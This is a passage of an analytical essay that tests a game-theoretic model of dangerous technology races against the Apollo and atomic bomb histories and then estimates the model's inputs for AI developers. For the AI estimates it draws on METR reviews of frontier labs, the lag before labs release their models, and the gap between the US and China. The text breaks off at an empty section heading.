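In January 1967 three American astronauts died when fire swept through their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, left a lot of flammable material in it, and fitted a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. NASA was in a hurry because President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, not because it had learned of a close rival. The Soviet Union had sent nobody into space for almost two years, during which the United States had flown ten crews. Nor was haste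 the only cause, since NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier to save weight and keep the system simple. Still, the fire shows that a fixed deadline can make a programme less safe even when it is already in the lead.

In April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1, although all three attempted uncrewed test flights had gone badly wrong. The parachute failed, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died. In this case the follower did take the greater risk. The Soviet Union knew its position in the race well because NASA published its plans, and it badly wanted a success in the fiftieth anniversary year of the Revolution. Its behaviour closely resembles that of the model's reckless follower, but political pressure to launch in time for a holiday would make any programme look the same.

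Both countries then stopped flying crews until October 1968 while they redesigned their spacecraft. A model in which each side chooses its safety level once cannot represent this pause, which suggests that an early accident can make the rest of a race safer. The space race also lacked the shared disaster on which the model's results depend, since a Soviet crash did no harm to NASA. Neither side had to hurry to stop a careless rival from winning and causing a disaster that harmed everyone.

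The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon comes closest to a direct test, because intelligence about a rival arrived before the plan was settled. In the summer of 1968, NASA planned to try out its lunar lander in Earth orbit, but the lander was late. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the next crew around the Moon without it. This was risky. No crew had yet flown on the Saturn V rocket, which had shaken violently and lost two engines on its previous flight. Without the lander, the crew would also have no spare engine if the main one failed in lunar orbit.

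NASA's leaders knew that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. In April the CIA had judged this possible in the second half of 1968, though more likely in 1969. In September an unmanned Soviet craft, Zond 5, flew around the Moon and brought two tortoises back alive. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, later wrote that NASA changed its plan because of the CIA's information. The engineers who worked out the new plan gave more weight to the late lander, because waiting for it would have delayed the programme by months. Both explanations are probably true, since the delay gave NASA a reason to look for another mission and the Soviet threat made a risky one easier to approve.

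The Soviet side behaved differently. NASA announced in November that Apollo 8 would orbit the Moon in December, so the Soviet leaders knew how long they had. A flight in early December could still have made a cosmonaut the first person to travel around the Moon. But their latest test craft, Zond 6, had lost its air and crashed on landing in November, and they did not send a crew. Information was nearly public, the gap was a few weeks, and the smallest lead would decide who came first. The model predicts that both sides will cut safety in such a race, but only the United States did. The deaths of the previous year may have influenced the Soviet decision more than the rival's position did.

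### The atomic bomb and decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb separately as evidence that developers take more risk when decisiveness rises. They reason that scientists in 1939 and 1940 had little idea what a bomb would require, so extra effort brought no predictable advantage. By 1942 the requirements were clearer, and governments began to race.

Much of their evidence comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The main unknown was the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed to keep a chain reaction going. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated it at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that "a pound or two" might be enough. The British government's MAUD committee settled on 10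 kilograms in July 1941. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but would have worked with less.

These estimates persuaded governments to act. American spending rose from $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to $1.8 billion in the three years after. But the estimates are a poor measure of decisiveness, because governments could use the critical mass to judge whether a bomb was possible, not how much a small lead would matter. Ord compares their earlier position to an auction in which even the losers pay their bids, since a country might spend a fortune and still get no weapon. Better estimates made it worth entering the race and spending more, but the model holds both choices fixed.

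Much uncertainty also remained after 1941. Ord calculates that the uranium plants cost more than 40 times what the MAUD committee had expected, and that producing each uranium bomb cost about 70 times what it had expected. The Americans dealt with this uncertainty mainly by spending money on several methods at once.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the continued publication of fission results as a sign that scientists were at first unwilling to give up safety. But publishing is not a precaution against accidents. Leo Szilard, the physicist who campaigned hardest for secrecy, wanted to keep the results from Germany and would have called that the safer course. The change from open to secret research is evidence that scientists feared a rival, but it does not show how carefully they worked.

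### Germany and the burning sky

That fear was the main reason for starting the American and British projects. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war, and Holloway mentions an estimate that only about 1,000 people ever worked on its project. Ord finds it puzzling that the United States and Britain spied so little on the German project, given how hard they worked to sabotage its supply of heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors.

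This is the strongest historical support for the claim that secrecy can be dangerous. The leader could not see its rival's position, so it hurried to beat a competitor that had largely dropped out. In doing so, it made a version of the mistake that the table lists for the follower.

The atomic bomb is also the only case in these histories that involved a possible disaster on the scale the model assumes. At a meeting in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay while scientists checked, but the United States went ahead with its first test, Trinity, despite these fears.

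Ord gives a different account, in which the physicists responded to the danger by immediately doing more calculations. These convinced Teller and the others that the air would not ignite. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) adds that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the probability very low, and that Teller was promoting fusion as a way to make bombs more powerful.

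The scientists had not finished checking whether the bomb could set off a runaway reaction when the Trinity test took place in July 1945. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that they needed further experiments to rule one out, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the theory only in 1946, and physicists at the Oak Ridge laboratory made the measurements in the 1950s. These showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The scientists were right, but they had accepted a small risk to everyone based on a calculation that no outsider could examine.

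Compton's account also includes a rare direct statement about enmity, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Compton thought a disaster worse than a rival's victory even when the rival was Hitler, so an enmity of 1 looks too high for people who believe a disaster would kill everyone.

By the end of 1944 it was clear to the Allies that Germany was not close to having a bomb. According to the model, a leader who learns this will take more care. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, decided he no longer had a reason to be there and left, but almost everyone else stayed and the work did not slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a note, citing Ellsberg's view that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. The project had other reasons to continue, including the war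 with Japan, concerns about the Soviet Union and the money already spent. Szilard remembered James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) argues that secrecy probably sped up the postwar arms race, because supporters of an all-out hydrogen bomb programme could point to inflated estimates of Soviet strength. The tests of 1952 and 1953 then made it public that the two countries were close together in the race. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test exploded with three times the predicted force and spread fallout over a much larger area than planned. Ord traces the accident to the designers' mistaken belief that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Haste may have made such a mistake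 more likely, but nobody chose to give up a known precaution, so the accident is not a clear match for the table, even though the race was close and public.

### Silence as a signal

The private-information condition assumes that a developer can keep its capability secret without giving anything else away. The atomic bomb project shows how hard that can be. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, published an important discovery about fission and got no response from America. One of Kurchatov's assistants later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to a history by the physicist Herbert York cited on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books. Flerov then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that there was a secret project, and in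 April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to call for a Soviet one, as recounted in a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

The letter's effect is hard to judge because Stalin had other sources. By October 1941, a spy had sent Moscow the MAUD committee's report, which stated plainly that a bomb was possible. The report was genuine, but Holloway describes how Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and nothing happened for months. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. According to the Wilson Center, his own scientists and intelligence on the British and American work both prompted the decision. Kurchatov was still pleading for more support years later. The crash programme began only after Hiroshima, when no one could doubt that a bomb would work.

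The Soviet leaders disbelieved a true report, and the US Air Force believed Khrushchev's false boasts. Both reactions depended on whether the listener trusted the information, which the model leaves out because it assumes that information is always accurate and that everyone accepts it. Flerov correctly inferred from the empty journals that the Americans were hiding something, but he could not tell whether they were one year from a bomb or ten. A rival in that position knows that there is a race but has to guess how far apart the competitors are.

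## Estimating the model's inputs for AI developers

An AI company knows far more about its rivals than Flerov could learn from the lack of fission papers in journals, because it can buy access to their models. But each company keeps its newest models to itself at first, so its rivals see only where it stood weeks or months ago. How much this delay matters depends on how far apart the rivals are. The leading American companies are further ahead of Chinese developers than they are of each other.

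The evidence is fairly good on information and the capability gap, but thin on decisiveness, enmity and the capability range. The model makes these three harder to estimate because it measures speed in units of safety. Converting those units into months draws attention to how much time a developer would gain by dropping its precautions, which discussions of AI races tend to neglect.

### What rivals can see

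When a company releases a model, its competitors can buy access the same day and run any test they like. They can also see its price, its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and usually a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American companies can examine China's finished models more closely than Chinese companies can examine the best American ones.

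Models still in internal use are much harder to observe. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, companies first use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months while testing and improving them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Companies also withhold most of what they know about their own rate of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that AI was not yet speeding up its research dangerously. It relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but published only summaries of these, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

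Some information leaks out anyway. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and Meta hired several from OpenAI in 2025. In March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, Fortune reported on a draft of the announcement that the company had left in an unsecured store of files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working secretly for Chinese firms.

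These leaks have different effects in the race model. Rivals learned from the draft announcement that Anthropic had made progress, which is the only kind of information the model includes. A new employee or a stolen file can also raise a rival's capability and so help it catch up.

### How far internal models run ahead

The best evidence on the deployment lag comes from METR, which has seen models and data that the companies' rivals have not. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR found that none of these was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Any significant lead those models had was therefore gone within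 about 9 to 13 weeks after the companies shared them.

The report gave each company a rough picture of where the industry stood but very little information about any one competitor, so a rival could not have used it to work out who was ahead. METR let participants remove non-public information and says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR later studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence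 interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

This would have been hard to see from public data alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models are also consistent with Anthropic having made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Even well-informed outsiders guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

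Anthropic's publications were an imprecise guide too. In August 2026 the company publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which added that a speed-up of more than double seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was literally true, but a rival would have learned more from an estimate of about two times.

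The lag can be longer for judgements about risk than for the models themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this finding on 5 November, almost four months later.

Some of the evidence may never become public. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw information it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. A rival would need this information to predict how the capability gap will change over the next year. Anthropic evidently believes its rivals don't already have it, or it would have had no reason to remove it.

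Information about what AI models can do is therefore best described as public after a delay of roughly two to four months, and information about how developers build them and what they expect to build next as private.

### How close the rivals are

A cyber-security test gives one measure of the gap between American companies. The UK's AI Security Institute checks whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first to succeed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed three weeks later, according to Aesop Academy's (2026) summary of a monthly report by the investment firm Air Street Capital. The test covers a single skill and cannot distinguish a model that barely passes from one that passes easily. Three weeks may therefore understate the gap between the companies, but the result makes a gap of many months in cyber-security unlikely.

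Broader indexes are harder to interpret. When METR included models from all developers in its study of Anthropic, it estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Either would make Anthropic look weaker relative to its rivals than it was, so differences in these scores measure the gap between companies poorly.

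In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each score an American model had reached on Epoch's index, it counted the months until a Chinese model matched it. Since 2023 the lag had averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from late 2025, the British AI Security Institute put the lag of open models behind closed ones at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over two years. This comparison is between open and closed models rather than countries, but it supports Epoch's figure because the strongest open models come from China.

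Both estimates cover released models only. If American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real gap is closer to ten months than seven. If Chinese companies also hold models back, the gap could still be seven months. Outside evaluators have not had the kind of access to internal Chinese models that METR has had to internal models in the United States, so nobody can say publicly which is right.

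Whether developers can tell who is ahead depends on whether the lead is longer than the deployment lag. A lead of three weeks is much shorter than a lag of two to four months, so when OpenAI examines a newly released Anthropic model, it learns that Anthropic is close but not which of them is ahead today. Each knows its own latest results but can only estimate the other's to within a few months. This corresponds to the model's private condition with a narrow capability range. The American lead over China is longer than the lag, so both sides can be fairly sure who is ahead, and the public condition describes their race reasonably well.

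### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure and suggest looking at what people expect. They argue that anyone who believes progress will be fast and predictable probably also believes that decisiveness is high. They also expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

In 2023 the first of these signs pointed to low decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at all job tasks by 2060.

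Expectations are very different now. METR tracks AI models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's original results showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Mowshowitz calculates that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. New models are also mostly iterations of old ones, so by both signs AI now looks decisive.

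But these signs show how fast the whole field is moving, while decisiveness is about whether the leading developer can turn a small lead into a win. If AI speeds up everyone's research equally, the field moves faster, but a company three months behind stays three months behind.

Even then, a three-month lead can be valuable. If time horizons double every four months, the leader's time horizon is about 70 per cent longer than the follower's.

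The better argument for high decisiveness is that AI may speed up the leader's research more than anyone else's, because the leader can use the best model to build the next one before rivals have anything as good. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If this continues, a lead of a few weeks could grow into one that no rival can close.

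So far the effect is strongest in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which mainly cover programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next depends on this kind of judgement. As long as people have to supply it, a better model gives the leader a smaller advantage than its test scores suggest.

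Followers have also caught up quickly. Anthropic appears to have made the jump to Mythos Preview through a real research advance that it kept secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes the company as attributing the gains to human research, with details too sensitive to publish. Although such an advance might be expected to give the most lasting lead, OpenAI passed the same cyber-attack test three weeks later. That is too little time to copy an advance and train a new model with it, so OpenAI must have been close already.

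The jump is also evidence of luck. If one idea can bring eight months of progress in two months, a company slightly behind may have the next such idea, which is what low decisiveness means in the model.

Followers can also learn from a leader's products through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Falling prices also help followers. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheap access to older abilities lets more developers enter the race, but it does not make reaching the frontier cheap.

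Small leads in the market have not proved permanent either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic was the smaller company when this began, and it could not have gained so much ground if an early lead in sales were decisive.

This suggests that a lead of a few weeks matters very little at present. It might matter a great deal if AI systems take over the judgement as well as the programming. A rival could not tell from public information that this had begun.

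### What a developer gains by cutting safety

In the model, a developer that drops its safety level from 1 to 0 gains one unit of performance. Decisiveness is the value of that unit, so estimating it requires knowing how much time precautions take. Even if a one-month lead is enough to win, the race is not dangerous in the model if dropping every precaution would save only a day.

Suppose that a developer would gain T months by dropping all its precautions, and that a lead of h months would give it a 75 per cent chance of winning. A lead of h months is then h/T units of performance. A 75 per cent chance means odds of three to one, and under the logistic curve the odds are e raised to the power of decisiveness times the lead. So

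m × h/T = ln 3, or m ≈ 1.1 × T/h

The journal article puts the switch between public and private information at a decisiveness of 6. For decisiveness to be that high, dropping all precautions would have to gain a developer more than five times the lead that makes it a three-to-one favourite. If that lead is three months, the precautions would have to delay the developer by well over a year.

There is almost no direct evidence on T. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even the split in computing power would have been only a rough guide to T, since the work that computing power cannot speed up may take more time.

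Testing before release gives a lower bound. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days of access to the model. Mythos Preview was used internally for at least six weeks before its announcement, but much of that time was not lost, because a company can use a model for its own research while testing it. Skipping such tests would probably save a developer about a month.

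Stricter precautions would delay a developer longer. It might put off its next training run until it understood why the last model misbehaved, or keep people in charge of research that AI could do faster. Nobody knows how long this would take, but a year is not an extreme guess. Precautions that take a month today may take a year once AI models are more dangerous, and in the information model this raises decisiveness even if nothing else about the race changes.

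The capability range, μ, can be converted in the same way. American companies can estimate each other's position to within about four months, so for them μ is four months divided by T, the time precautions take. That gives 1.3 if precautions take three months and 0.33 if they take a year. With an enmity of 0.9, the 2013 formulas give almost the same risk under public and private information, at 52 against 53 per cent with three months of precautions and 88 per cent under both with a year. With an enmity of 0.5, openness is somewhat safer, at 33 against 41 per cent and 78 against 85 per cent. The formulas don't settle whether openness or secrecy is better, because they leave out luck, and including luck made secrecy safer in the corrected simulation. They do suggest that when two companies already know they are close, learning the exact gap changes the risk less than one might expect.

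### The cost of losing

Enmity (η) is easier to judge when expressed as a choice. A developer values a rival's safe win at 1 − η, the same as its own win with a safety level of 1 − η. Enmity is therefore the highest chance of disaster that a developer would accept to win itself rather than let its rival win safely. At 0.9, the value in the main simulation, a developer would accept a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

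That is hard to believe of anyone who thinks a disaster could kill everyone, as Compton's remark about the Nazis suggests. It is more plausible for smaller disasters, since a company might well rather see a serious accident set back the whole industry than go bankrupt itself.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity may be high because the rivals are already enemies or because the technology is powerful enough to make the loser insecure. They contrast such a technology with a next-generation fighter jet, for which even bitter rivals would not take large risks because coming second would do them little harm.

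The first reason hardly applies to American companies. They compete for staff and customers, but they operate under the same government and would share many of the benefits of a safe system. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did, and to start assisting that project. A company that kept this promise would have an enmity near zero. No company has had to keep it yet, and investors have since put enormous sums into these companies in the hope that they will win.

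Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. This suggests that Amodei takes the risk of disaster seriously. But a slowdown would also suit a company that was ahead, so his call is weak evidence about how much Anthropic would mind losing.

Distrust can look like enmity. A company may say it has to win because its competitors are reckless, but in the model that concern falls under the rival's safety level. Enmity covers only what the company would lose if the rival won *safely*. Proof that a rival is careful would therefore reduce distrust but not enmity.

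Both reasons apply to the United States and China. They are military rivals, and many officials expect AI to change the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, at some cost to its own companies. This shows that the government will accept a financial cost to stay ahead, but not how much risk of disaster it would accept. Enmity between the two countries is probably well above that between companies, but no evidence determines its value.

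### Three sets of guesses

The tied-rivals formula, s = min(1, 2/(mη)), now needs only enmity and the two lengths of time. The table gives the risk of disaster for low, middle and high guesses about each. The last column roughly represents the United States and China, using the conditions for untied rivals, an enmity of 0.9 and a follower seven months behind. These are scenarios, not estimates of the real risk.

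| Time gained by dropping all precautions | Lead that gives a 75% chance of winning | Decisiveness (m) | Tied, η = 0.2 | Tied, η = 0.5 | Tied, η = 0.9 | Seven months apart, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 months | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 33% | under 1% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 4.4 | 0 | 9% | 49% | 32% |
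| 12 months | 1 month | 13.2 | 24% | 70% | 83% | 47% |

With middle guesses for the inputs, both developers take full precautions. Raising enmity alone to 0.9 makes no difference, nor does cutting the decisive lead alone to one month. Raising only the time that precautions take, to a year, creates a risk of 9 per cent. The risks are large when two or three inputs are high together, because the formula multiplies decisiveness by enmity.

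Enmity can increase the risk less than the other inputs can, because it cannot exceed 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the product, while lengthening precautions from three months to twelve quadruples it. Lowering enmity can still help a great deal, as in the last row, where reducing it from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 83 to 24 per cent.

The follower in the last column is much less of a threat when precautions add little delay. A developer seven months behind cannot catch up by dropping all its precautions if that saves three months, but it can if that saves a year. In the last row, the leader responds to this threat by lowering its own safety level to 0.59, while the follower chooses 0.15.

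In the first two rows, what the rivals know also makes no difference. The loss to a developer from a small cut in safety is proportional to its chance of winning, p, while the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), which is always smaller. If decisiveness times enmity is no more than 1, the loss is at least as large as the gain for every developer, strong or weak, so they all take full precautions under all three information conditions. On the middle guesses, a company could ignore the race model when deciding whether to publish its capabilities.

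This reassuring result depends on how dangerous developers think their technology is. In the model, a developer that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. Many people who build AI would put the chance far lower. Suppose that dropping every precaution raises the chance of disaster only from 0 to 20 per cent. A cut in safety then adds a fifth as much risk, while the prize for winning is nearly the same. Tied rivals start to cut safety when decisiveness times enmity passes 0.4, instead of 2 as in the original model. With the middle guesses and an enmity of 0.5, the product is 0.55, and both developers now drop their precautions completely. They accept a one-in-five chance of disaster in a race that the table shows as perfectly safe, and if they have underestimated the danger, the real chance is higher.

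## Assumptions that AI development does not meet

The scenarios above vary the race model's inputs but keep its structure, in which two rivals compete once for a single prize, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows development. None of these assumptions describes AI development well. For most of them, the formulas are simple enough to work out whether a correction raises or lowers the risk, and whether it changes which is safer, public or private information.

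In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people outside government do much of the research. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because researchers mostly use it to sharpen their concepts and to learn what will not work. That is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but a weaker defence of a mathematical model, because the model's predictions depend on its particular assumptions.

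### More than two rivals

At least five American companies and six Chinese ones are now building advanced AI models, whereas the races to build the bomb and land on the Moon were nearly two-sided. The United States and Britain pooled their work on the bomb against a German project that turned out to be small, and the Soviet project became a crash programme only after Hiroshima. In the Moon race, Soviet design bureaus competed with each other for money, but NASA was still competing against a single government.

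Armstrong and colleagues solved their model for any number of teams, n. With no information, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ηn), where μ is the capability range and η is enmity. With private information, a team with capability x chooses x/[η(n − 1) + 1]. With public information, the leader still chooses Δ/η, where Δ is now its lead over the second-best team. That lead averages μ/(n + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two.

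| Enmity (η) | Capability range (μ) | Teams | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 67% | 85% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 5 | 87% | 91% | 89% |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams always add risk when capabilities are public. If capabilities are private and vary widely, extra teams can reduce risk, as in the last row, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.9, a third team makes a private race safer only if the capability range is above about 4.6. The estimates for American AI companies were 0.33 and 1.3, so more rivals add risk for them whether capabilities are private or public.

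Openness also improves safety less when there are more rivals. When the capability range is no larger than the enmity, the winner's average safety level is higher under public than under private information by a fraction (1 − η)/(nη), where n is the number of teams and η is the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 50 per cent higher with two teams and 20 per cent higher with five.

More rivals can still raise the risk when luck helps decide the winner. If n tied rivals know each other's capabilities, the same balance of losses and gains as before gives a safety level of n/[(n − 1)mη], where m is decisiveness and η is enmity. In the scenario where precautions take a year, a three-month lead gives a 75 per cent chance of winning and enmity is 0.5, the risk rises from 9 per cent with two rivals to 32 per cent with three and 43 per cent with five. On the middle guesses, the risk stays at zero however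 many rivals there are, because mη is no more than 1 and there is risk only when it exceeds n/(n − 1), which is always more than 1.

A model with a different structure gives a similar result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI models more capable. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the figure for three companies from a published scenario, so only the differences between the figures are results of the model. The probability stops rising at four companies because each is then devoting as much computing power to this research as the model allows.

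Several of these companies are also based in rival states, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves this complication for later work. In the 2013 model, a close domestic competitor can limit the leader's precautions more than a foreign one, even though enmity between the United States and China is higher. The model calculates the time available for precautions by dividing the leader's lead over each rival by that rival's enmity, and the shortest result is the limit. Suppose an American company leads an American competitor by three weeks, with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese competitor by seven months, with an enmity of 0.9. The American competitor limits the leader to about three and a half months of precautions, while the Chinese one would allow nearly eight. With these leads, the Chinese competitor would be the tighter constraint only if enmity between the American companies were below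 about 0.09.

The number of rivals may matter less than this suggests. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level, because a firm that stops knows that the other will see it and stop as well. They note that the argument extends to any number of firms, but every firm would have to see every stop immediately, which would be difficult with eleven developers in two countries.

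### No single finish line

Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) contrasts AI with building a nuclear weapon or landing on the Moon, which had clear endpoints. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that military AI has no endpoint, only capabilities that keep accumulating and soon spread to others. In their view, a country could achieve a lasting win only by permanently disabling its rival.

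If they are right, losing does less harm than the model implies. If a developer expects AI to matter equally in each of the next ten years, and coming second would hurt it for only one of them, its enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The risk for tied rivals then drops from 83 per cent to zero in the previous section's most dangerous scenario, where precautions take a year and a one-month lead gives a developer three-to-one odds of winning.

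A race without an end can also be more dangerous, because developers take the risk again with every generation of models. A risk of 9 per cent per generation compounds to 38 per cent over five, assuming that nobody learns from earlier rounds or changes speed between them, as the rivals can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A race without an end is therefore safer than a race with one only if the prize shrinks fast enough to offset the risk from the extra rounds.

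The nuclear and space races had no clear finish line either. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that Germany surrendered before the United States had revealed or used the bomb, and that a decades-long stalemate with the Soviet Union followed. In the space race, the Soviet Union put the first person in space, but the United States put the first person on the Moon. The lack of a finish line therefore weakens the model for all three technologies and is no special reason to doubt it for AI.

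A stronger objection is that AI could create a finish line by improving itself, because a small lead would then grow until nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, that chips and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that followers will catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. The last point holds only if returns do diminish. Under steady exponential growth, a follower that starts three months later stays three months behind, and the difference in what the two can do keeps widening. METR found no obvious bottleneck that will stop Anthropic's acceleration over the next year. This also counts against Arbel and Tokson's reply, though a year is short for an argument about lasting dominance.

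Developers respond to the prize they expect, so their beliefs may matter more than the facts. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the American government treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Arbel and Tokson report that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that believes there can be only one victor has high enmity even if the finish line does not exist.

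A race can also be reckless without a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns continuous profits that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as the danger is low relative to the extra profit, both firms keep advancing whatever the other does.

Continuous profits change the information condition, because an AI company has to show customers what its models can do, and rivals learn it at the same time. The Manhattan Project earned nothing by revealing its progress. An AI company can keep its newest model secret for a few months, but if it depends on sales, it cannot stay in the private condition for the whole race. The space programmes resembled AI companies in this respect, since the US and Soviet governments wanted the world to see their successes.

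### Harm from any developer

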